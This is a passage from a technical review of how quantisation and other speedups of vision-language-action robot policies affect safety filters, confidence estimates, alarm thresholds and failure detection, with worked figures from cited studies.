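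A proof about the original network may not hold for the quantised one. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) explains that verification methods for standard networks are not sound for quantised ones, so they can certify a property that the deployed network lacks. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) calls full-precision arithmetic an unrealistic assumption for real hardware. Learned filters often lack such a proof altogether. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) recommends statistical calibration or run-time checks after training, and an engineer would have to repeat any calibration on the quantised version.

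There appears to be no published test of a quantised learned safety filter on a robot. The nearest older case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally chose its turn commands from a large table, and its developers compressed an early version about a thousandfold into 45 small neural networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found flight paths on which the networks would let two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, even assuming perfect sensors, an instant response to each command and an intruder that flew straight.

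This compression replaced a table with networks and did not reduce the precision of existing weights, and a collision under the networks does not prove that the table would have avoided it. Earlier work had mostly tested single decisions, such as whether the system turns when an intruder is straight ahead. A series of individually plausible decisions can still end in a collision, so a quantised filter needs tests over whole movements as well as single decisions.

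### Checking less often

A developer can also save time by running the filter on only some actions. At 0.25 m/s, a gripper moves 12.5 mm in a 50 ms control period. If the filter checks every fourth action, the gripper travels 50 mm between checks, including 37.5 mm during unchecked actions. Those actions would use up a 20 mm safety margin in 80 ms, before the second of them had finished.

If the filter checks one action and the robot then holds it for the whole 200 ms, the result can be just as bad. Hu and colleagues use a continuous-time barrier condition, in which h may fall at a rate of at most 10h per second. With 20 mm of room, the filter allows an approach at 200 mm/s. If checks are 50 ms apart, the gripper moves 10 mm before the next check slows it. If they are 200 ms apart, it moves 40 mm and ends up 20 mm past the limit, even though the action passed the check. *Control Barrier Functions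 in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) states that meeting the continuous-time condition only at the moments of checking is not sufficient for safety. A slow filter can also make the robot chatter, switching rapidly between corrections, according to *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (2024).

An engineer can compensate for longer intervals between checks with a wider margin. In *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024), the extra margin that guarantees safety between checks grows in proportion to the interval. If h can fall by at most 0.25 m/s, the margin is 12.5 mm for checks every 50 ms and 50 mm for checks every 200 ms. The robot must then stay further from everything, which makes some tasks impossible in a crowded workspace.

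Other parts of the filter can run less often with little increase in collisions. Agarwal varied how often the system measured the position of an obstacle moving at 50 mm/s, while the barrier program still checked every action. The collision rate stayed between 22.8% and 24.8% for measurement intervals from one step to twenty. It rose to 28.4% at forty steps and 30.0% at eighty, close to the 30.3% of a filter that never updated the position. The tracker was already wrong by almost 50 mm on average, which may be why more frequent measurements helped so little. A faster obstacle, such as a person's hand, would leave much less room to measure less often.

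### A filter that reads the policy's attention

A filter for a grasping robot must not treat the object to be grasped as an obstacle. Asking a vision-language model to distinguish the target from obstacles takes too long to repeat at every step. In *Your Model Already Knows* (June 2026), Park, Zhang and colleagues present KNOWS, a filter that identifies the target using π0.5 itself. It reads one of the model's attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each part of the input influences another. The researchers logged every head during four episodes and picked the one that focused most reliably on the object the robot was about to approach.

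At the start of an episode, KNOWS fits an ellipsoid around every movable object. At each control step, it updates the ellipsoids' positions, identifies the object with the most attention relative to its size in the image, and treats all others as obstacles. If no object clearly ranks first, it treats every object as an obstacle. A barrier program then corrects the action, or stops the arm if no safe action exists.

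Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and ran 50 episodes per task. They compared KNOWS with π0.5 alone and with a filter that received the obstacle's true position from the simulator once, at the start. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision.

| Tasks with moving obstacles | No filter | Obstacle located once | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.5% | 62.0% | 29.0% |
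| Object | 48.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Goal | 90.0% | 90.5% | 30.5% |
| Long | 82.0% | 80.5% | 34.0% |
| Average | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |

On average, KNOWS reduced collisions by about 44 percentage points compared with the filter that located the obstacle once, which hardly improved on having no filter. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS had more collisions than that filter in seven of eight comparisons. Its advantage therefore depends on fresh information at every step, which also makes it computationally demanding.

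Finding the objects in the image takes 19.3 ms per step, locating them in space 9.1 ms, identifying the target 9.4 ms and solving the barrier program 11.4 ms. The total averages 49.3 ms over 200 steps, which nearly fills the 50 ms control period. There is no figure for tail latency, but if individual times varied around the average with a standard deviation of only 1 ms, roughly a quarter of the steps would miss the deadline. The measurement used two large workstation GPUs, one for the policy and one for the filter.

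The attention signal itself adds only 0.8 ms to each policy call. The policy uses a merged attention routine that never writes the full attention map to memory, so Park and colleagues attach hooks, small pieces of code that save the data entering each attention layer, and recompute only the part of the map they need.

KNOWS was not tested with a compiled or quantised policy, so the effects described here are inferences. A compiled engine, like those in the GR00T pipeline, normally returns only the outputs chosen at export, so the hooks would have nothing to save. If the surrounding code treated this as "no clear target", the filter would steer the gripper away from the bowl it had to pick up, and developers would soon notice the failed tasks. If the code kept using the last known target, the filter would go on ignoring that object after the robot had turned to something else, so collisions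 might increase even while tasks still succeeded. The engineer can avoid both outcomes by exporting the required layer inputs as extra outputs, though this would slow inference somewhat. Quantisation would leave the hooks in place but might make the attention pattern less distinct, so the choice of head and the threshold for a clear lead would both need new tests.

Sharing one GPU would cause a different problem, though this too is inferred. A policy call takes 243 ms and yields eight actions, or about 30 ms of GPU time per action. Adding 19.3 ms for the object detector uses almost all of the 50 ms control period, before counting the filter's other steps. If the detector had to wait for a policy call to finish, the filter could miss nearly five control periods in a row. A policy three times as fast would need only about 10 ms per action, so acceleration would make it easier to keep the filter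 in this case.

### A filter that is too slow for the robot

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, August 2026) describes a learned filter that accepts constraints in ordinary language, such as "avoid the wine bottle". The vision-language part of π0.5 turns the camera images, the constraint and the robot's state into a list of 2,048 numbers, which a critic uses to score the proposed action. When the score is too low, the filter can respond in two ways.

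In sampling mode, the filter generates up to 200 alternative actions, scores them all and picks the acceptable one closest to the original. This takes about 220 ms per step, more than four times the 50 ms control period. The simulator pauses until the filter has finished, so the delay doesn't affect the reported success and collision rates. On a physical robot, a gripper moving at 0.25 m/s would travel 55 mm during those 220 ms.

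In direct-switching mode, the filter executes the action of a second network trained only for safety. This takes about 43 ms, of which 42 ms is spent encoding the images and the constraint. With camera input, direct switching had slightly fewer collisions than sampling (44% against 46% in a grasping task and 66% against 72% in a wiping task). However, success in a task that involved stacking three blocks fell from 52% to 33%. Direct switching is fast enough to fit within the control period, but both modes leave too many collisions to be ready to protect a person.

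Sampling can be faster than this. Nakamura and colleagues score 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 ms, though with a different critic and GPU. Tabbara and colleagues suggest training a network to output the nearest safe action directly. *FAITH* (2026) does something similar on simulated systems and reports better results than a search over 1,025 sampled actions.

The remaining 42 ms is harder to remove safely. An engineer could quantise the vision-language model that does the encoding, but the critic was trained on the original model's encodings and would then receive slightly different ones. Speeding up the filter could therefore change its behaviour, as speeding up the policy can, and here the change could shift the safety boundary.

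### What a filter does to the speedup

Reports of acceleration usually give the time for the policy alone. If the policy's time falls from T₀ to T₁ and a filter adds a fixed time F to each call, the overall speedup is (T₀ + F) / (T₁ + F). The GR00T pipeline cut the time per call from about 126 to 40 ms, a speedup of 3.15. Adding the 49.3 ms that KNOWS takes raises these times to 175.3 and 89.3 ms and lowers the speedup to about 2.0.

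| Filter added to both versions | Time added | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 3.15 |
| Barrier program of Hu and colleagues | 0.356 ms | 3.13 |
| Barrier program of Agarwal, P99 | 2.2 ms | 3.04 |
| Direct switching of Tabbara and colleagues | 43 ms | 2.04 |
| KNOWS | 49.3 ms | 1.96 |
| Sampling of Tabbara and colleagues | 220 ms | 1.33 |

The table combines figures from different systems, so it illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict the speed of any real robot. The GR00T times are from a Jetson Thor, while the filters ran with other policies or controllers on other processors. The table also counts the filter once per policy call, but KNOWS checks every action. For eight actions, the combined computing time would fall only from 520 to 434 ms, a speedup of 1.2. A robot can do some of this computing while its arm is moving, but that does not reduce the processor's workload.

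Developers who report speed have a reason to drop the filter, because leaving KNOWS out can raise their result from 2.0 to 3.15 without making the policy any faster. Running the filter on every fourth action brings part of the same gain. Dropping the filter may also improve task success. In the Spatial tasks with moving obstacles, π0.5 succeeded in 66.5% of episodes with KNOWS and 86.5% without a filter, but removing the filter raised collisions from 29% to 84.5%. Success scores fail to reflect safety problems in other tests as well. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that fifteen policies with success rates above 90% still broke a safety rule in 18 to 28% of simulated runs.

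Removing a check can be reasonable if someone measures the consequences. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone whose safety filter limited its speed whenever the model was uncertain. The limit was active for an average of 18 seconds per mission and made flights run out of time, so the developers disabled it and changed several other parts of the filter. Crashes fell from 11 to 9, compared with 27 without any filter. The new filter as a whole was therefore no worse, but the speed limit may still have been useful, since the other changes were made at the same time.

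Developers can often reduce the filter's computation instead. Agarwal follows the obstacle by tracking a few image points, which takes 3.1 ms per update, compared with 458 ms to run the detector again. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the filtered action, so the robot doesn't have to run a general-purpose solver at every step. The formula has different forms in different regions of the state space, and the method detects when the robot crosses from one region into another. Between crossings, the robot applies the same form to each new state and still filters every action.

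## Confidence estimates

A safety filter can keep the gripper away from the technician's hand, but it won't detect that the arm is about to drop the bowl. A confidence estimate is meant to warn of such failures. Whether the warning still works after optimisation depends on how the robot computes the estimate and how an engineer sets its threshold.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence estimate is calibrated if the robot succeeds in 80% of the runs with a confidence of 0.8, and likewise for every other value. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far an estimate is from being calibrated. To calculate it, an engineer sorts the runs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of runs in its bin.

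Suppose a robot attempts a task 100 times. In 50 runs it reports a confidence of 0.9 and succeeds 40 times, and in the other 50 it reports 0.6 and succeeds 30 times. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. A robot that reported 0.7 every time would have an ECE of zero, because 70 of the 100 runs succeed, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the runs that will fail.

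AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a confidence estimate separates failures from successes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The constant estimate of 0.7 scores 0.5, and the robot with the worse ECE scores 0.62.

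The same contrast appears in real policies. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence estimates for π0.5. A predictor that always returned the average success rate had an ECE of 0.017 and an AUROC of 0.500. The paper's own method had a higher ECE, 0.062, but an AUROC of 0.876. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0), reflects both calibration and the ability to separate successes from failures. It was better (lower) for the paper's method, at 0.068 compared with 0.094.

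Calibration matters when someone reads the confidence score as a probability. An alarm that fires when the score falls below a fixed value depends mainly on how well the scores rank the outputs, though it also needs a threshold that suits them. An engineer who compares signals only by expected calibration error (ECE) can therefore choose the wrong one. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, the small unquantised model had a lower ECE for the confidence it wrote out as a number (0.011) than for the confidence computed from its token probabilities (0.053). But the written number had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, while the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.95.

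### How to get a confidence value from a policy

Some VLA models choose actions from a fixed list of tokens, as a language model chooses words. OpenVLA, an open model of this type, controls seven action dimensions (six for movement and one for the gripper). For each dimension, it assigns a probability to each of 256 possible values and picks the most likely one. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, estimate confidence by averaging the probabilities of the seven chosen values. Six probabilities of 0.9 and one of 0.6 give a confidence of 0.86.

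This average measures confidence in the next movement, which can differ from the chance of finishing the task. Zollo and Zemel ran four token-based models on simulated LIBERO tasks, with 500 runs for each combination of model and task suite, and compared the confidence before the first movement with the outcome. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. In the combinations they followed over time, calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or worsened. Near the end, a policy can have high confidence in its next movement even though the task has already failed.

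Two corrections reduced calibration error in tests. A prompt ensemble rewords the instruction in 20 ways, such as "lift the bowl" for "pick up the bowl", and averages the confidence values. The robot executes only the action for the original wording. With OpenVLA, this cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial tasks, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. Platt scaling replaces a confidence c with σ(αc + β), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An engineer fits α and β to past runs with known outcomes. Fitting a separate pair for each action dimension lowered calibration error more than using one pair for all dimensions, by almost 20% in some cases.

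Models such as π0.5 and GR00T generate continuous actions from noise, so they have no token probabilities to average. One substitute is to generate several action chunks for the same image and measure how much they disagree. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested two versions of this with π0.5. One draws five chunks from different starting noise. The other keeps the noise fixed and compares the original model with four copies whose weights have been slightly altered. When objects were in unfamiliar positions, the altered-weights version was better at ranking failures, with AUROCs of 0.96 against 0.94 on Spatial tasks, 0.64 against 0.48 on Object and 0.89 against 0.85 on Goal. This may be because different noise can produce different but equally good movements, such as passing a cup on the left or on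 the right, so the chunks can disagree even when the robot is likely to succeed.

An approach that needs less computation attaches a small component, called a head, to features the policy already computes. Huang and colleagues train such a head to estimate how familiar a situation is by predicting coin flips. Training assigns each step of each successful demonstration a random list of +1s and −1s, which the head learns to predict. If a situation occurs only once, the head can memorise its values, and their average square is 1. If it occurs 100 times with different random values, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero and has an expected square of 1/100. A large output therefore indicates an unfamiliar situation. Platt scaling, fitted on runs with known outcomes, then converts the output into a probability of success.

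On OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, a confidence query took 64.9 ms with this head and 712.9 ms with a prompt ensemble. Huang and colleagues also used the head to decide when to hand control briefly to a stronger policy. Handovers in 10% of runs raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%, while random handovers in 9% of runs gave 89.7%. They selected those runs using complete recorded trajectories, so the gain might be smaller when the decision is made during a run. Over 151 runs on a physical arm, the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.104.

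*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty with a formula instead of a trained network. The formula compares the current features with those from the training demonstrations and returns a value near 1 when none are similar. On SmolVLA, the version that reads the vision-language features was up to about 50 times faster than comparing two separately trained policies, and about as good at predicting which tasks would fail. Researchers have also trained failure detectors directly on hidden states, as in *SAFE* (2025).

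### Speedups that remove the signal

Each of these methods needs signals that an optimised program might no longer provide. The table lists the most likely losses. These are inferences from how the methods work, since none of the studies removed the signals through optimisation.

| Source of confidence | What it needs | Speedup that removes or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each chosen token | The engine returns only the chosen action |
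| Repeated samples | Several action chunks for one image | Fewer samples, or a batch size fixed at one |
| Prompt ensemble | About 20 extra model runs | A batch size fixed at one, or a tighter time limit |
| Head on vision-language features | New features for each estimate | Cached features |
| Head on the action generator | Values from a particular denoising step | Fewer denoising steps |

If an inference engine for OpenVLA returns only the action, it outputs seven numbers instead of 1,792 probabilities, and the confidence calculation has no input. An engineer can prevent this with almost no overhead by also exporting the probability of each of the seven chosen values.

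Cutting the number of samples is harder to notice, because the program may keep returning a value. Going from five samples to two makes the estimate of disagreement noisier. With a single sample, the variance is zero on every frame, so the robot always appears fully confident. Some statistics libraries instead divide by the number of samples minus one and would return NaN in this case, which a validity check could catch.

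GR00T's engines accept one input at a time, so five samples need five calls and take 200 ms, which is longer than one call of the unoptimised model. Samples that differ only in their starting noise could share one pass of the vision-language part, saving some of that time. Estimates from samples with altered weights are harder to keep because a compiled engine normally contains one fixed set of weights.

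Using fewer denoising steps affects one of Keller and colleagues' two main confidence heads. That head reads the action generator at the ninth of ten steps. A policy cut to four steps would never produce this input, so an engineer would have to refit the head at another step. The other head reads the vision-language features and would keep working. But if the robot reuses those features for several action chunks, as *EagleVLA* does, the confidence value can't change until the next vision-language pass.

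Changing how often the policy runs can also distort a confidence estimate that depends on time. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* that averaging OpenVLA's token uncertainty over a whole run gave an AUROC of only 0.468 on long tasks, because the many ordinary steps diluted the short burst of uncertainty before a failure. Taking the highest sliding-window average preserves such bursts, but the window covers a fixed number of steps, so it spans half as much time if a faster policy makes predictions twice as often.

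The prediction head from Huang and colleagues has a similar dependence, because it takes the step number as an input. The step number matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but can indicate a failure after the lift. Without this input, the head's Brier score on OpenVLA-OFT worsened from 0.107 to 0.166. If re-scheduling doubles the number of steps per second, the robot reaches step 40 at the point in the task where it used to reach step 20, and the head would compare it with the wrong stage of the demonstrations.

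### When the threshold no longer fits

A confidence signal that still ranks runs correctly after optimisation can fail if its threshold is left unchanged. Suppose a monitor gives each run a failure score, with higher scores meaning more danger. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for successful runs and 2 for failed runs. An alarm threshold of 1.645 gives false alarms in 5% of successful runs and detects 64% of failures. The AUROC is 0.92.

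Now suppose optimisation lowers every score by 0.3. Scores then follow N(−0.3,1) for successful runs and N(1.7,1) for failed runs. The distance between the two groups has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.92, but the alarm at 1.645 detects only 52% of failures. False alarms also fall, from 5% to 2.6%. The robot interrupts its work less often, and its developers may mistake this for an improvement. Lowering the threshold to 1.345 restores both original rates.

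A different change can cause the same drop in detection but can't be corrected in the same way. If optimisation lowers only the scores of failed runs by 0.3, detection at the old threshold again drops to 52%, but AUROC also falls to 0.89. Lowering the threshold to 1.345 brings detection back to 64% but raises false alarms to 8.9%. Platt scaling can't avoid this trade-off, because with a positive α it keeps the runs in the same order.

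To tell the two cases apart, an engineer has to run the optimised policy and collect scores from both successful and failed runs. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time, 100 runs give only about ten failures, too few to distinguish 64% detection from 52%.

### Conformal thresholds after compression

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold so that it comes with a guarantee. For an alarm, the engineer collects scores from n successful runs, sorts them and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

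k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the false-alarm rate the engineer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. Lee and Har used 50 successful runs per task suite. With n = 50 and α = 0.05, k is 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score. The probability that the next successful run stays at or below the threshold, called coverage, is then at least 95%. With fewer than 19 runs at this α, k is larger than n, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and the alarm never sounds.

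The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with any earlier one would not change the statistics. Runs recorded under the same conditions with the same model usually qualify. The guarantee applies only to successful runs and does not cover the share of failures that the alarm detects.

Compression breaks exchangeability if the old scores came from the reference model and the new ones from the compressed model. In the example above, if optimisation raised every score by 0.3, coverage at the old threshold would fall from 95% to 91%. If it lowered every score by 0.3, coverage would rise to 97%, but detection would fall.

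Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, studied how rounding scores affects coverage, the probability that the set of answers a system returns contains the correct one. In their system, several computers score the possible answers to a question and send compressed scores to a central computer, which returns every answer that passes a threshold. They prove that recomputing the threshold from scores compressed in the same way preserves the full coverage guarantee. Using a threshold computed from uncompressed scores lowers coverage by a bounded amount that shrinks as the number of bits grows. With 8-bit scores from GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 language models, coverage stayed within 0.003 of the full-precision value. This is a mild test compared with a 4-bit policy, because Dubey and Huo rounded only the finished scores, not the models' weights.

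Compression can make the result less useful even with a recomputed threshold. In *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026) removed half of the prunable weights from Qwen2.5-1.5B and used the pruned model to sort texts into 14 categories. After they recomputed the threshold, the set of categories returned for each text contained the right one about 90% of the time, as intended, but held 10.1 categories on average. When they chose which weights to remove with more regard for the scores, the average fell to 8.6 and the set contained the right category just as often. The equivalent on a robot would be an alarm that keeps its 5% false-alarm rate but detects fewer failures.

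Shihab and colleagues also stress that the data used to set the final threshold must not be used to choose the compressed model. An engineer who tries ten quantisation settings and keeps the one with the best alarm results on 50 runs needs new runs to set the threshold. Both studies concern language models, but the coverage theorem applies to any score, including one from a robot policy, provided the runs are exchangeable. If the robot moves to a new bench with different lighting, its runs no longer meet that condition, whatever the model's numerical precision.

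### Measurements of quantised models

Zollo and Zemel seem to have published the only measurement of confidence in a quantised VLA model. They tested OpenVLA in simulation at full precision and in 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The table gives ECE, with task success in brackets.

| Task suite | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.088 (82.8%) | 0.070 (84.4%) | 0.067 (82.2%) |
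| Object | 0.060 (88.0%) | 0.057 (87.6%) | 0.091 (85.0%) |
| Goal | 0.151 (75.8%) | 0.140 (76.0%) | 0.161 (71.2%) |

At 8 bits, calibration was slightly better on all three suites. At 4 bits, it improved on one suite and worsened on two, most clearly on Object, where ECE rose by half. Small differences in this table mean little, because with 500 runs in 12 bins, each bin holds about 42 runs and its success rate has a standard error of around six percentage points. The results suggest that 8-bit quantisation did not greatly harm calibration in this model. They don't show whether an alarm would still work, because Zollo and Zemel reported no AUROC and did not test a fixed threshold on the quantised versions.

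The prompt ensemble also lowered the 4-bit model's ECE on Object from 0.091 to 0.066, close to that of the full-precision model without an ensemble. But running 20 extra prompts could use up the time quantisation saves.

Language models show a similar mixture, but with more signs of damage at low precision. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), 4-bit models mostly had slightly lower confidence than the originals. The drop was 13% and 11% for LLaMA-2-7B on two datasets, 10% for Mistral-7B on a third and 6% for Qwen-7B on a fourth. Such a drop may be a simple shift, and *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which recalibration repaired the confidence of quantised models. It also cites a finding that 4-bit quantisation did the most damage on inputs the original model was already unsure about, which are the inputs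 that should make a robot ask for help.

*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that quantisation narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, a loss that a new threshold can't fully repair. Average confidence rose on some tasks and fell on others. The composition of the sample data used to calibrate quantisation mattered more than its size, and a mixture of borderline and ordinary examples worked better than borderline examples alone. Adding some difficult scenes to GR00T's ten ordinary samples would be easy to try.

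At 4 bits, the small model in *Bigger or Cheaper?* lost its ability to rank errors and also became less reliable at reporting its confidence. The researcher had asked it to write down its confidence after each answer. It gave a readable number 99% of the time at 16 bits but only 64% at 4 bits, because it often returned just the answer. A program that treated a missing number as "no warning" would lose over a third of its checks. Using memory for a larger model more than made up for the lower precision. A 4-bit model with 7 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the 16-bit model with 2 billion. But the larger model needs more computation, which a robot may not have available.

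*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of quantisation. It tests 16 quantisation methods on ten CLIP-type models, which match images with text and do not generate answers or actions. Of 20,160 evaluations with 8-bit weights and activations (the values passed between layers), nearly 40% showed a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the full-precision model, and 8.5% showed improvements in both accuracy and calibration. The paper's explanation is that rounding masks weak, fine-grained features, so the model relies more on coarse, robust ones.

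The gains depended on the model and on what Bouguerra and colleagues quantised. Calibration often improved in models pre-trained on curated data, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 49% in those trained on LAION, a large and noisy collection of web images. Quantising the text encoder after training raised ECE by 98%. Refitting one number, the scale applied to the model's scores, corrected much of this and brought average ECE down to 1.1%. The original models had an ECE of 6.9%, but they were not refitted, so the comparison makes quantisation look better than it is. Quantisation often improved resistance to noise, but it made the models less accurate on images from a different distribution.

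*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026), a study of image classifiers meant for robots, found a similar weakness with weights stored in 4 bits and activations left at higher precision. The accuracy of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, fell only from 79.85% to 78.94% on clean ImageNet pictures, but from 39.46% to 33.84% with severely altered contrast and from 33.18% to 28.88% with heavy random noise. A small adapter trained on ordinary images recovered nearly half of the loss under altered contrast. ResNet50 lost almost no accuracy, but its file shrank only from 98 to 91 MB, so most of its weights had probably stayed at full precision.

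Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence. If accuracy falls by five points in poor light but confidence does not fall, the model becomes overconfident in the conditions where a robot most needs a warning. Compressed policies can have a similar weakness that standard tests miss. In *SPAR* (2026), a VLA model with some of its parameters removed nearly matched the original on standard LIBERO tasks. When cameras, lighting, instructions and starting positions varied, it succeeded in 78.20% of runs, compared with 84.45% for the original.

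*Bigger or Cheaper?* shows how a fixed threshold can fail on degraded images. The researcher set a threshold on clean images so that the model would answer 90% of them, and left it unchanged. The 4-bit model with 2 billion parameters gave confident wrong answers on 2% of clean images and 12% of images with strong glare. The 4-bit model with 7 billion parameters gave none in either case and instead declined to answer more often. Each condition had only 100 images, and the comparison has no 16-bit model, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from quantisation and how much from the model's small size. An engineer can settle that question for a particular robot by running the reference and optimised models on the same degraded images, each with its own threshold set on clean images.

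## Failure flags and logs

A robot responds to a low confidence value only if some code compares the value with a threshold and passes on the result as a failure flag. Other flags indicate that a component produced an invalid output or took too long. The log records all of these flags.

### Invalid output, missed deadline and predicted failure

An invalid-output flag means that a component ran but produced no usable answer. The policy may return NaN, the object detector may find nothing in the image, or the barrier program may have no solution because the gripper can't retreat fast enough. A missed-deadline flag means that an answer came too late. The answer may still be good, so the robot needs a clock to detect the problem. A predicted-failure flag means that the task will probably fail even though every component is working normally, for example because the bowl is slipping out of the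 gripper.

Suppose an optimised policy server returns each action chunk as 16 rows of seven numbers and nothing else. This interface drops all failure flags without an error message. If the barrier program has no solution, the server still has to return 112 numbers, so it might repeat the last valid action. If the detector finds no hand, the filter receives an empty list of obstacles and treats the space as free. A chunk that arrives 80 ms late looks the same as one that arrives on time, and the format has no field for a failure score.

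Some widely used robot software does not enforce limits on a model's outputs. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) reports that OpenVLA's deployment script sends the model's outputs to the motors without checking their bounds, and that π0 streams its actions over a network connection without validating them. LeRobot, an open robotics library, includes a step that limits positions, but developers can easily leave it out.

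An engineer can fix the interface by making it return a few more values with each chunk: the time of the camera images, the time inference finished, the failure score and a status for each safeguard. The status should distinguish "no problem found" from "did not run", because otherwise a robot with a missing detector would appear never to fail.

Optimisation can also break the clock check. A CPU sends work to the graphics processor and carries on without waiting for the result. The example code in NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance* uses one command to launch a recorded CUDA graph and another to wait for it to finish. A timer that stops between the two commands measures only the launch, so the missed-deadline flag would not appear even if inference took 200 ms.

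### Predicting failure from hidden states

A failure detector can read a policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. *SAFE* takes them from the final layer, just before the model converts them into actions, and combines them into one vector per policy call. When the researchers plotted these vectors for π0-FAST, a token-based version of π0, those from failing runs fell in the same region even when the tasks differed. In one run, the vectors moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot. The shared region suggested that a single detector could work for many tasks, including new ones.

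The detector is a network of only one or two layers. The researchers train it on successful and failed runs, and each run needs just one label for its outcome, not the moment when it went wrong. In the simpler of two versions, the network g scores each vector e separately and the detector adds up the results:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

The function σ keeps each term between 0 and 1. If the term is 0.1 in each of 20 policy calls, the score ends at 2, but if it jumps to 0.9 after the tenth call, the score ends at 10. The other version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier vectors.

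The alarm threshold changes during a run. At each point, it is the average score of successful runs plus a margin set by conformal prediction. Because the score accumulates with each policy call, a robot that replans twice as often after optimisation would need new thresholds.

On simulated tasks that were not used in training, the simpler version had an average AUROC of 0.78 across four combinations of model and benchmark. The best alternative, which compared each hidden state with its nearest neighbours from earlier runs, reached 0.74. Measures based on token probabilities reached at most 0.62 on the two models that have them. Some methods that draw ten action samples did slightly better than *SAFE* on individual models, but the sampling made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower. *SAFE* adds less than 1 ms per call, so it suits robots whose developers are trying to speed up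 inference.

The researchers also tested 13 tasks on a physical arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. *SAFE* again ranked failures best, but in the two failed runs they illustrate, the flag came only after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. A flag that late can stop the robot from continuing a failed run, but it can't prevent the failure.

Collecting failed runs is expensive and can be dangerous. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid them by combining two scores that need only ordinary demonstrations and successful runs. The first measures how unusual the hidden state is compared with those from the training data:

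d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the current hidden state, μ is the average hidden state over the training data, and Σ describes how the values vary together. If the hidden state were a single value with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 6.5 would be three standard deviations from the average, giving d² = 9. The detector calculates this distance for each action in the chunk and takes the largest. It always uses the same starting noise, so differences between hidden states come from the scene, not chance.

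The second score compares consecutive action chunks. If a chunk has ten actions and the robot executes five, the other five cover the same moments as the start of the next chunk. If the new plan puts the gripper 12 mm from where the old one did during a 40 mm movement, the mismatch is 12/40 = 0.3. In a precise 8 mm movement, the same 12 mm would give 1.5. A change of plan is sometimes appropriate, so the detector smooths this score heavily over time and reacts only to persistent disagreement. The detector raises the alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

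Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six physical tasks with π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1, and this one scored between 0.63 and 1.00. The detector raised the time per call from 77 to 78 ms for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 ms for X-VLA.

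The detector performed less well at a fixed threshold. In a block-handling task with X-VLA, it gave no false alarms but caught only 52% of failures. The researchers had set the thresholds from 20 successful runs at a 5% false-alarm rate. By the conformal formula given earlier, each threshold is then the highest of the 20 scores, so one odd run can make the detector much less sensitive. The method also misses failures in which the hidden states and the actions both look normal, such as when a robot confidently ignores its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on the method alone when a robot works around people.

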